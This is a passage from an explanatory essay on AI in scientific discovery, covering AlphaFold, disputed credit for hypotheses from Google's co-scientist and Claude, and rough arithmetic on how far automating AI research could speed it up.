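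AlphaFold works partly by comparing versions of a protein from many species. If a change at position 20 usually goes along with a change at position 75, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold combines many such clues with what it learned from about 170,000 known structures. No biologist works out a protein's shape this way in their head, so AlphaFold did not succeed by imitating how scientists think. It did depend on excellent feedback, since laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures it learned from.

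AlphaFold answers one well-defined question, while other systems try to propose hypotheses. In February 2025 Google presented an AI co-scientist, which Lange and colleagues describe as built around hypotheses developed under a scientist's guidance. In one demonstration, researchers asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within days it suggested that these pieces use tails from different viruses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already found this but had not yet published it. However, the system had access to an earlier paper by the same group that contained an important part of the answer.

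A similar dispute followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the central idea may have come from the group. Outsiders would need a full record of Claude's inputs and outputs to determine what it contributed. Without that record, the case is poor evidence that a model can form important hypotheses on its own.

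Even an excellent hypothesis usually needs an experiment, and experiments take time. If a project takes two months of reading, planning and analysis and ten months of growing cells and measuring them, a system that did all the mental work instantly would shorten it from twelve months to ten. The system could save more time if its hypotheses were good enough to reduce the number of experiments, or if, like AlphaFold, it made some measurements unnecessary. Slow experiments would delay even a scientist with a perfect brain, so they are not evidence that the machine lacks something brains have.

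### AI research itself

Research on AI should be unusually easy to automate, since nearly all of it happens on computers and much of it produces a score. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

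OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

Automating a quarter of the work doesn't make research a quarter faster in any simple sense. If 26% of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

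1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Doubling the speed would require half of the work to take no time, so it is unsurprising that Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its progress. The real gain could be smaller than 1.35 because people have to check the automated work and every project competes for the same chips. It could also be larger if AI speeds up the work that people still lead.

Faster research could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If one generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next improvement takes 1.3 times as much work, that improvement arrives in 87% of the time the last one took. If research becomes only 1.3 times as fast and the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much work, it takes 15% longer. The share of work that Claude leads doesn't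 measure how much harder the next improvement will be, so we can't use it to tell which case is closer to the truth.
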